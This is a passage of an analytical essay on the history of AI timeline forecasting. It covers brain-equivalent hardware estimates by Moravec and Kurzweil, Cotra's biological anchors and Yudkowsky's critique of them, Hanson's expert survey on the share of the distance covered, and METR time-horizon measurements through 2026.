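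AI Impacts' range of 2027 to 2055 comes from the three emulation levels alone. Sandberg and Bostrom had published their own dates for when a $1 million project could buy the hardware. They got 2042 to 2087 by extending the price trend for ordinary computers, and 2019 to 2044 by extending the trend for supercomputers. The first range implies a tenfold improvement about every 6.4 years and the second about every 3.6, so the choice of trend moved their dates by 23 to 43 years.

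Moravec's first date had already passed in Grace's table because she allowed a much higher price. His date was when hardware matching the brain would cost $1,000, but she thought someone would build an AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million. A machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth roughly $1 million. A $1,000 machine that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times as much, so she could not see why buyers would wait for the price to fall that far.

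His views on price had changed a great deal. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how his estimates developed.

| Time of estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
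| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but the price he considered affordable fell more than a millionfold. If transistor prices fall a hundredfold every decade, as he assumed in 1974, the higher estimate adds ten years to his forecast and the lower price adds more than thirty. So his date moved later mainly because he had stopped expecting anyone to spend heavily on AI. Companies have since spent billions of dollars on computing for AI, so his 1974 assumption about spending looks better than his later ones.

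Moravec's dates changed little between 1998 and 2009. In 1998 he expected home computers to have enough computing power to match the brain before 2030. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he put the gap between a typical PC and the brain at a factor of a million and expected it to close in 30 or 40 years, so between 2029 and 2039. In an updated version, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), which went online in 2009, he put the gap at a factor of 10,000 and expected it to close in 20 or 30 years, between 2028 and 2038. Both versions predict a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

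Grace thought the later article had lengthened his forecast because cost reductions had slowed since 1990. But the remark about cost is already in the 1999 version, and in context it seems to mean that robotics researchers bought ever cheaper machines of the same power before 1990, and more powerful machines at about the same price afterwards. Both versions add that computing power for a given price doubled every year in the 1990s, faster than before.

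The hardware came close to Moravec's schedule, which called for 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030. At the price of the 2023 AMD graphics card described earlier, $1,000 bought about 78 trillion operations a second. This comparison somewhat overstates his accuracy, because the card reaches that speed only on parallel arithmetic. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023, which was about 250 times too high.

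### Trading software against hardware

The formula sets the computation an AI needs equal to the brain's. But the amount needed also depends on the software, since better software can reach the same performance on a slower machine. Grace gave the example of two Go programs that judge a move by simulating how the game might continue. MoGo could play as well with 64 simulations as FatMan, a weaker program, did with 1,024. The first human-level AI might therefore need far more or far less computation than a brain.

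How much this damages the forecast depends on how much hardware better software can save. If even large software improvements save only a little, AI will arrive at about the time of brain-equivalent hardware, but if small ones save a lot, the brain's figure is a poor guide to the date. Grace had seen suitable data only for chess and Go, so she couldn't say which case applied. She argued only that someone with no idea whether engineers design minds better or worse than evolution did could reasonably use the brain's figure as a middle estimate.

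### Was software the bottleneck?

Most AI scientists who had talked to Muehlhauser thought software would hold AI back more than hardware would. He quoted the example of a honeybee. Computer hardware had probably matched its brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors and worked with others to build a home.

Moravec thought computers had been much too slow for AI, and blamed the field's lack of progress on thirty years of research with 1-MIPS machines. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought in the early 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

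Hanson challenged this in a published exchange with Moravec in March 1998. He argued that if progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Moravec's examples of progress were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need a lot of computing, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained. Progress in the fields Moravec cited might not carry over to those problems.

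Moravec replied that taking the machines from 99 percent of AI laboratories would give the remaining 1 percent a hundredfold increase in computing power, equal to about seven years of progress. But the political fallout, he said, would probably cut funding by 90 percent. He also thought researchers such as McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intuition is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of computation and knowledge.

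The later history of speech and image recognition favours Moravec's view, since old ideas began to work when cheap parallel hardware arrived. Language models favour it more, because they computed over huge amounts of text and so acquired much of the knowledge missing from the fields that Hanson considered limited by knowledge.

Moravec also explained how he could be wrong. If robots still lacked some animal or human skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain, then brains would have some ability that computers lack. Even with hardware near his estimate, robots in 2026 still cannot do many household jobs. That doesn't settle the matter, because a defender can always say that he underestimated the brain's computing power or that the software is merely late.

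The software delay is the only input with no data behind it. According to a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 and the software for intelligence to follow by 2029, a delay of nine years. Muehlhauser thought every allowance for software he had seen was a gut guess. The delay may also depend on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. AI Impacts noted that if brain-equivalent hardware already exists but human-level AI does not, this is some evidence that hardware matters less than the method assumes.

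### Allen's complexity brake and Kurzweil's answer

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made the best-known case for a software bottleneck in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They were disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, the point at which machines far more capable than people would transform the world. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch.

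Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because of what he called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance takes more work. *The Complexity Brake*, a post by Arnold Kling, quotes his description of the brain as an extreme case, because evolution has shaped every structure in it for a particular purpose, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

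Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain cannot contain that much separate design, because the genome doesn't have room for it. He put the genome at about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after compression, and assumed that roughly half of that described the brain. He concluded that the rest of the brain's complexity must come from repeated structures and learning. Moravec had made a similar argument in 1998, comparing brains to blocks of marble that learning carves into individual sculptures. Kurzweil also cited Grötschel's production plan as evidence that software improves quickly, though it was probably an unusually favourable example.

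The genome argument limits how long the brain's design can be, but a short design may still be very hard to find. The argument does weaken Allen's claim that researchers would have to understand millions of specialised structures one by one.

Researchers went on to build neural networks out of simple repeated parts and train them on data, with little help from new discoveries about the brain. This fit neither man's plan very well. Allen had argued that advanced software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, but language models show that a program can write, translate and reason about many subjects without that understanding. The brake he described may still apply to neuroscience, but progress in AI did not depend on progress in neuroscience.

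### Open Philanthropy's verdict

By the time Muehlhauser finished revising his review for Open Philanthropy in July 2016, he had decided to give brain-equivalence forecasts "very little weight". He cited the huge range of estimates of the brain's computing power, the trade-off between hardware and software, and the likelihood that software was the bottleneck. His most important objection was that operations per second are too narrow a measure. Better algorithms or specialised chips could matter enormously in practice without much changing that number, and he saw no clear way to extrapolate progress in them.

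He noticed that the hardware forecasts agreed closely with expert surveys. The two weren't fully independent, though, because many experts had probably known Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates for years.

His own 70 percent interval for human-level AI was 10 to 120 years, which from 2016 means 2026 to 2136, and he called this estimate unstable. He was confident that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years, and by his strict definition, which requires capable robots, he was right. The evidence he reviewed seems to justify such a wide interval, but the interval did little to help the organisation decide how urgently to act.

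### From running a brain to training one

Four years later, Open Philanthropy published a similar but much more elaborate forecast. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, whereas Moravec had estimated how much it would take to run one. Moravec knew that training and running could require different amounts. In 1998 he imagined supercomputers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would learn from large sets of examples and pass the results on to every robot. But his dates depended on the price of the robot's computer.

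Cotra used several reference points from biology, which she called anchors, to estimate the amount of training:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does while a child grows up.
- The evolution anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history that led to humans, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ operations.
- The genome anchor assumes a neural network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has units of information.
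- The neural-network anchors assume a network about as large as the brain. Cotra estimated how many examples it would need and how much computing each would take.

The neural-network anchors had several versions because a program that must plan for a year may need far more computing to learn from each example than one that gets feedback within seconds. Cotra weighted and combined the anchors, then calculated when somebody could afford the training, allowing for cheaper computing, larger budgets and better algorithms. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), reported her result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

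Grace's 2013 data had a small part in this. Cotra explained, in a passage Alexander later quoted, that she chose not to study Grace's report in detail because most of it predated the neural network boom and the results were hard to convert into the form she needed. She relied on a summary by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. By his reading, the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months across Grace's six areas. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, in which the computation needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner halved every 16 months.

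Cotra then assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can improve performance on a narrow benchmark faster than they can improve a general ability that nobody can yet test. Grace had given the same reason for expecting well-defined metrics to overstate progress.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote the essay as a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

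- how much computing is available
- how much people know about building minds
- how much computing an AI needs at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can chart the growth of available computing power, but not how much AI will need. The brain's computation is a single measurement of what evolution needed, and engineers using other methods may need a different amount.

He illustrated this with electricity. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers could first draw 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy differently. He thought they would also use computation differently, and that forecasters missed this only because they knew so little about either.

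Yudkowsky also thought the brain's figure must be higher than the true minimum. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a computer can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. He added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, though this is weaker evidence, since a brain that wastes energy could still be running an excellent algorithm.

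On this view, Cotra's estimate was predictably too high, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less computing. Her model allowed for better algorithms by reducing the computing required at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky denied that a steady reduction could represent the invention of a new method. By his calculation, her rate implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, 2006 methods should have been able to match the neural networks of 2021 with 50 times as much computing, which he thought was absurd.

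He also cited Platt's law, which holds that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. Alexander's review found that the law fits only roughly. Moravec's 1988 forecast and Kurzweil's 2001 forecast each put AI 22 years away, and Vinge's 1993 forecast put it 30 years away. The figure for Moravec may be wrong. In comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano pointed out that Moravec's 1988 book gave two dates for when a computer would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine. A supercomputer costing $10 million would reach that power before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky had treated the first date as a prediction of AI itself. By Moravec's account, the supercomputer came early, when Virginia Tech built one of that power in 2004 for about $6 million.

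### The replies

Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied in the same comments that computing deserved the most attention because it had changed the most. It had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few powers of ten. He thought a good forecast should include computing, labour and time, but that most of the variation would come from computing.

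Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, objected that a constant amount of labour still produces new algorithms. She asked whether the chatbots of the 1960s could compete with GPT-3 however much computing power they had. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range within which more computing power helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range. Performance could then keep rising smoothly with computing power even as methods changed, because researchers would switch to a new method whenever the old one stopped improving.

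Christiano's chess results are consistent with this. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used, but modern hardware would have made the winner's computing well over a thousand times cheaper. Hardware therefore mattered more for matching the 1995 winner, but software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old program could not make good use of a modern machine.

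Xu's suggestion answers Yudkowsky's 2006 example without requiring old methods to match new ones. But as Kosoy noticed, if every algorithm eventually stops benefiting from more computing, a forecaster cannot assume that today's methods will work when scaled up to the size of a brain.

### How the anchors had fared by 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander judged that Cotra had been right about the hard parts, namely that AI would improve mainly through more computing and that better algorithms would act much like a multiplier on it. Her predictions for spending and computing prices were also close. Her main mistake was about algorithmic progress, the part she had studied least. She estimated it at about 30 percent a year, while Epoch's figures for 2020 to 2025 put it at about 200 percent.

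The comparison comes from John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. "Effective" computing means the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. A trillionfold increase would take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the actual rate. Correcting only the expected rate of algorithmic progress would reduce the 22 years to about 13.

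Grace's data would not have prevented the error. Even with the fastest rate in Christiano's summary, a halving every 13 months (growth of about 90 percent a year), the trillionfold rise would take about 17 years. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 ImageNet winner had become an easy task. Grace's report contained a hint of this, because SAT solvers had improved much faster on problems that took minutes than on those that took less than a second.

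Using several anchors instead of one made little difference to the forecast. According to Alexander's retrospective, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so a model with only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days, gives almost the same date. He couldn't tell whether this came from good method or luck.

Alexander thought Yudkowsky was partly right. The new kind of AI that was supposed to make the calculation irrelevant had not appeared, and progress had stayed smooth enough to measure. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before the 2050s, either because current methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or because researchers would find better ones. Alexander thought the first had happened. That supports Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's forecast was too late more than his claim that nobody could estimate the date from computing.

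With Epoch's figures, Davidson's version of the model predicts human-level AI in 2030. Alexander took this as evidence that the method works, since 2030 is near the middle of current opinion as he sees it. But agreement with opinion is weak confirmation, as Muehlhauser had pointed out about the surveys of his day, because many of the people surveyed or cited have been watching the same trends. The corrected model also uses growth rates from after Cotra's 2020 forecast. Her original model gave less than a 10 percent chance of dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified one reason in an earlier review. The model used single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved, so its range of dates left out much of the uncertainty about both.

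## Forecasting AI from the share of the distance covered

Moravec and Cotra both had to guess how much computation an AI would need. Hanson's method avoids that guess by starting from what researchers have seen their own fields achieve. The question involves three levels of ability: where a field stood twenty years ago (A), where it stands now (B), and where it would have to be to match people (C). The share of the distance covered is

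f = (B − A) / (C − A)

and if the field keeps the same pace,

years left = 20 × (1 − f) / f

A field that has covered 20 percent of the distance in 20 years has four times as much still to cover, which takes another 80 years at the same pace. At 10 percent it has 180 years left, and at 5 percent it has 380. Small differences between low estimates change the forecast a lot. An expert who says 4 percent implies 480 more years, and one who says 6 percent implies 313.

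The argument for this method is that experts know the past better than the future. Someone who has worked in a field for twenty years has seen what it achieved in that time, so the forecaster asks them to describe that progress and then extrapolates from it.

Hanson first estimated progress in his own area. In 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI, 21 years after presenting a paper at the field's main international conference. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 27 percent of its sentences true, and 8 percent both true and about something important or at least salient in the video. Hanson guessed that his area had come 5 to 10 percent of the way in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he thought progress had slowed, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big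 advance. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go", and maybe many centuries. At the pace he estimated, the remaining distance would take 180 to 380 years, so his lower limit of a century was cautious.

### The answers

Hanson kept asking people until 2017. The table adds the years left at the same pace, counted from the date of each answer.

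| Field | Who answered | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in AI | Hanson and a few others, 2012 | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
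| Language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | Not given | None |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Early vision in humans | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| No particular field | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | Not given | 380 |
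| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster for 2–3 years | 380 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz, 2016 | At human level 20 years earlier, now past it | Not given | None |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster for 5 years | 180 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster for 5 years | 380 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

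Peter Norvig gave Hanson an answer in 2014 that doesn't fit in the table. He said that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that programs had become far better than people at finding every page relevant to a query, and that answering deeper questions was still a long way off.

The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one person who noticed acceleration, but that was true only of the early answers. Four of the answers now listed, all from 2014 or later, report acceleration. Kautz and Legault both dated it to the previous five years, about when neural networks began to win speech and vision contests.

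### Fields as researchers saw them twenty years earlier

Hanson had people judge each field by its old definition to avoid a selection effect, because anyone looking back can define a field around something that went well. Someone in 2013, for example, could have named "recommending films from millions of past ratings" as their field and reported enormous progress, but few people in 1993 would have listed that skill among the things AI had to achieve. A survey full of such answers would make AI look much closer to human ability than it was.

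A drawback of the rule is that it also excludes lines of work that nobody had thought of at the start. Training one large network on a huge amount of text was not a field in 1992, so Hanson had no veterans of it to ask about its progress. Yet that approach later improved performance in several of the fields on his list at once.

Four years later, a larger survey of machine-learning researchers reused the method. It asked them how long they had worked in their area, what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time, and whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of that period (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). The sample no longer depended on whom Hanson happened to meet. But the survey defined human level by "the tasks studied in this area" without specifying a date, so it lost his protection against fields that redefine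 themselves around their successes.

Some participants in the same survey were also asked directly when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer gave a 50 percent chance within 40 years. Other participants, who were asked first about particular occupations and then about the automation of all occupations, gave a median of 90 years for the same chance, even though a machine that can do every task can surely do every job. Answers to direct questions are therefore not a reliable standard for judging the longer dates from Hanson's method.

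### Four weaknesses

Hanson's sample was small and informal. He put the question to people at conferences, workshops and private events, often after they had given a talk. Fourteen named people answered, and most fields had only one respondent. One of the fourteen, Meese, studies human vision, not AI. Hanson avoided one common problem by not seeking out people who were already interested in human-level AI.

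A more serious problem is that nobody told the respondents what 1 percent of the distance meant. Faltings said that programs had already passed people twenty years earlier at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a list of conditions. Kautz said they had been at human level then and had gone beyond it since. Rossi, an expert in the closely related field of constraint reasoning, said 10 percent. Perhaps Faltings and Kautz were thinking of solving a problem that somebody has already written down, while Rossi included working out what the conditions are. Both are sensible readings of "human-level", but the first leaves no distance to cover, while Rossi's 10 percent in twenty years implies another 180 years at the same pace.

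One reader of Hanson's post asked what "distance" could mean in research. If intelligence consists of many separate tricks that are about equally hard to find, as Hanson was inclined to think, then counting those found so far gives a reasonable rate of progress. If it depends on a few general principles, as Yudkowsky thought, the count is much less informative. Finding one of five principles in twenty years would be 20 percent of the distance, but the other four could follow quickly or not for centuries.

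The third weakness is the assumption of a constant pace, because acceleration too slight to notice can change the forecast by centuries. Suppose a field covered 5 percent of the distance in twenty years while its pace doubled. It would have covered about 2.1 percent in the first decade and 2.9 percent in the second, a difference that would be hard to notice from memory. If the pace kept doubling every twenty years, the field would reach human level in another 68 years, compared with 380 at a constant pace.

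The pace also depends on research inputs such as computing and funding. The 2016 survey asked people how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if computing had become only 5 times cheaper, instead of the actual 20 times. The median of 64 answers was 50 percent less. If they were right, even steady progress required exponential growth in computing, so a forecaster who assumes the same pace also assumes that this growth will continue. The forecast would lengthen if hardware progress slowed and shorten if spending surged.

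Finally, a forecast for human-level AI has to combine the answers for separate fields, which range from "done" to thousands of years. Averaging the shares gives a different result from averaging the years. If two fields covered 5 and 20 percent of the distance in 20 years, the average share is 12.5 percent, which implies another 140 years at the same pace, but their separate forecasts average 230 years. If an AI needs every ability, neither average is right, because the slowest field determines the date, which on Husfeldt's answer is around the year 6000 or later. Progress in that field may speed up, though, if abilities in other fields help with it.

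### Software curves and a median of 2083

Around the end of 2012 Carl Shulman, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, reached a less extreme conclusion using a similar method. In an online discussion he said that he had looked at many curves of software improvement in games, speech, vision and navigation, and that big innovations didn't seem to be arriving much faster than before. Extending the trends suggested that machines would need decades to match people even on many tasks that required far less than general intelligence.

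His other reasons had less to do with software. AI had already had about sixty years of rapidly improving hardware, and he expected that improvement to slow sharply as transistors approached the size of atoms. New technologies such as solar panels had taken decades to compete with old ones. He also noted that, among AI researchers, belief in human-level AI before 2050 was common mainly in groups formed around enthusiasm for it. He put his median near the end of the century and warned that the estimate was unstable. When a colleague asked for a year, he averaged his last several predictions and got 2083.

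Yudkowsky was astonished, and said that if he learned human-level AI had arrived only in 2120, without any catastrophe to delay it, he would conclude that computing had almost stopped improving within 10 to 20 years, that academic AI had stagnated, and that the machine-learning methods financial traders used had reached a limit or stayed secret. Shulman answered that components really were due to reach atomic size in about 10 to 20 years, and that computing could slow without stopping. He asked Yudkowsky how much of the remaining distance to human-level AI the field had covered from 1992 to 2002, and from 2002 to 2012.

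Someone else objected that machine learning had been doing very well. Shulman agreed, but said they should ask how that success showed up in performance figures for particular tasks. He also pointed out that nobody had yet applied Hanson's question to the fields making the most progress.

Performance figures were a good test, and they soon contradicted his reading of the trends. Within five years, programs had come close to professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls, outperformed a practised person on ImageNet and beaten one of the world's best Go players. Navigation took longer, as the history of driverless cars shows. His curves described the methods in use up to 2012 fairly well, but they couldn't show what would happen when researchers replaced those methods.

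### Why chess was easier to predict

In 1989 the date of a computer chess champion was much easier to extrapolate. Most of the 43 specialists Levy questioned that year still missed it, even though they had twenty years of regular progress to go on, as Muehlhauser pointed out in his 2013 essay for MIRI. Twenty-eight guessed later than the correct year, 1997, and eleven of those chose 2010 or later, so about a quarter of all 43 were at least 13 years too late. Their record was not terrible, though, since 31 of the 43 guesses fell within 12 years of the right date.

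Kurzweil did better by extending the trend in chess programs' ratings. Unlike Hanson's respondents, he had a unit of progress, the Elo point, and a target on the same scale, the world champion's rating. Programs were gaining roughly 50 points a year, so a forecaster only had to divide the remaining gap by 50 to estimate the number of years left.

Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could repeat this for human-level AI. Apart from chess, he knew of no software trend that had been as regular over several decades as the hardware trend. Software seemed to progress irregularly, because it may depend on mathematical insights whose timing is very hard to predict. He told a story about the mathematician David Hilbert, who in the early 1920s ranked three open problems by how soon he expected them to be solved. Hilbert thought everyone in his audience would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,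 some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and nobody would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental (not the solution of any ordinary polynomial equation). The transcendence proof came within a few years, Fermat's last theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

Muehlhauser also listed events that could break a trend even if somebody found a good one. Progress could slow if hardware stopped getting cheaper, the easy discoveries ran out, or people decided they didn't want machines more powerful than themselves. It could speed up if neuroscientists worked out the brain's algorithms, or if a "Sputnik moment" convinced governments that advanced AI was coming and started a race.

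He concluded that nobody should be 70 percent confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70 percent confident that it would take more than 100. On this view, there is at least a 30 percent chance that AI arrives after 2043 and at least a 30 percent chance that it arrives before 2113, so nobody should hold Hanson's estimate of "at least a century" with much confidence.

Earlier specialists were more cautious than people often suppose. In a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973, the most common forecast was that adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years away. AI Impacts reports that fewer than a third of the participants expected it by 1992. Muehlhauser counted "more than 50 years" as correct, on the assumption that AI would not arrive by 2023, but that answer covers any later date, including both 2030 and 4000.

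### A unit of distance, at last

Since 2025 forecasters have had a measure that resembles the one Hanson lacked. METR, an organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), calls this the time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

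chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The values for the first four models come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and those for the last come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

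| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours (range 8.5–55) |

The time horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The latest values are very uncertain because the models are near the limit of what the test can measure. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

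When Hanson's calculation is applied to real data, the result depends almost entirely on the scale. Suppose human level means completing a task that takes a person a year of work, or about 2,000 hours. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT, in late 2022, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and Mythos Preview reached 16 hours about three and a half years later. Measured in hours, AI covered 0.8 percent of the distance in that time and would need about 430 more years at the same pace. Measured in doublings, it covered 61 percent and would need a little over two more years. An expert asked in 2012 for "the share of the distance" AI had covered was unknowingly choosing between such scales.

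Doublings fit METR's record far better, but they aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

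### What the time horizon leaves out

Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, so they take longer than someone who knows it well. METR also expects horizons to vary by several powers of ten across different kinds of valuable work, the same unevenness that appeared in Hanson's table.

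In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that success half the time is a low standard. His objection is reasonable, since the horizon of Mythos Preview falls from at least 16 hours to about 3 at 80 percent success. If the fitted curve holds at higher success rates, the horizon at 95 percent would be about half an hour or less, though METR would need many more short tasks to measure that properly. Marcus gave watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly as an example of what we can't learn about from the graph. Fourteen years earlier, Hanson had been impressed by a program that wrote a true sentence about a simple video a quarter of the time.

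AI models appear less capable in data from inside companies than on the benchmark. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, used figures from Google and OpenAI on how their own staff use AI. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predicted. Some gap was to be expected, because real requests are messier than test tasks and the people who time them know the work. METR estimated that this familiarity could make up to a tenfold difference, which would not explain the whole gap.

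METR updated its tests the same month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but did worse where the work called for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

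There is also direct evidence against a constant pace. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes Claude, and estimated that the company's models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Naam cites two economists who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Hanson's assumption of a constant pace fails under either explanation, though the evidence covers only one company over one year.

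### The long forecasts in 2026

Experts now expect human-level AI far sooner than Hanson's calculation implied. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed experts in April and May 2026. They gave a median 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it comes before 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80 percent gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

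The definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. It excludes physical work, so robotic grasping, which had one of the longest waits on Hanson's list, can't delay the date.

These are still opinions, and the panel has already proved too cautious about the near future. When the survey opened, the best 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview was measured at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

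| Forecast | Date it implies | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cardie: language 20% of the way | 2093 | Contradicted for most of the field |
| Kautz: language 10% of the way | 2196 | Contradicted for most of the field |
| Shulman: decades to match people on many narrow tasks | 2030s or later | Contradicted in speech, images and Go |
| Shulman: median for human-level AI | 2083 | Open, but later than most experts now expect |
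| Hanson: at least a century | 2112 or later | Open, but its steady pace has not held |
| Dollar: grasping under 1% of the way | About 4000 | Open; robots' hands are still far behind |
| Muehlhauser: no confidence in under 30 or over 100 years | No single date | Still reasonable on the evidence he had |

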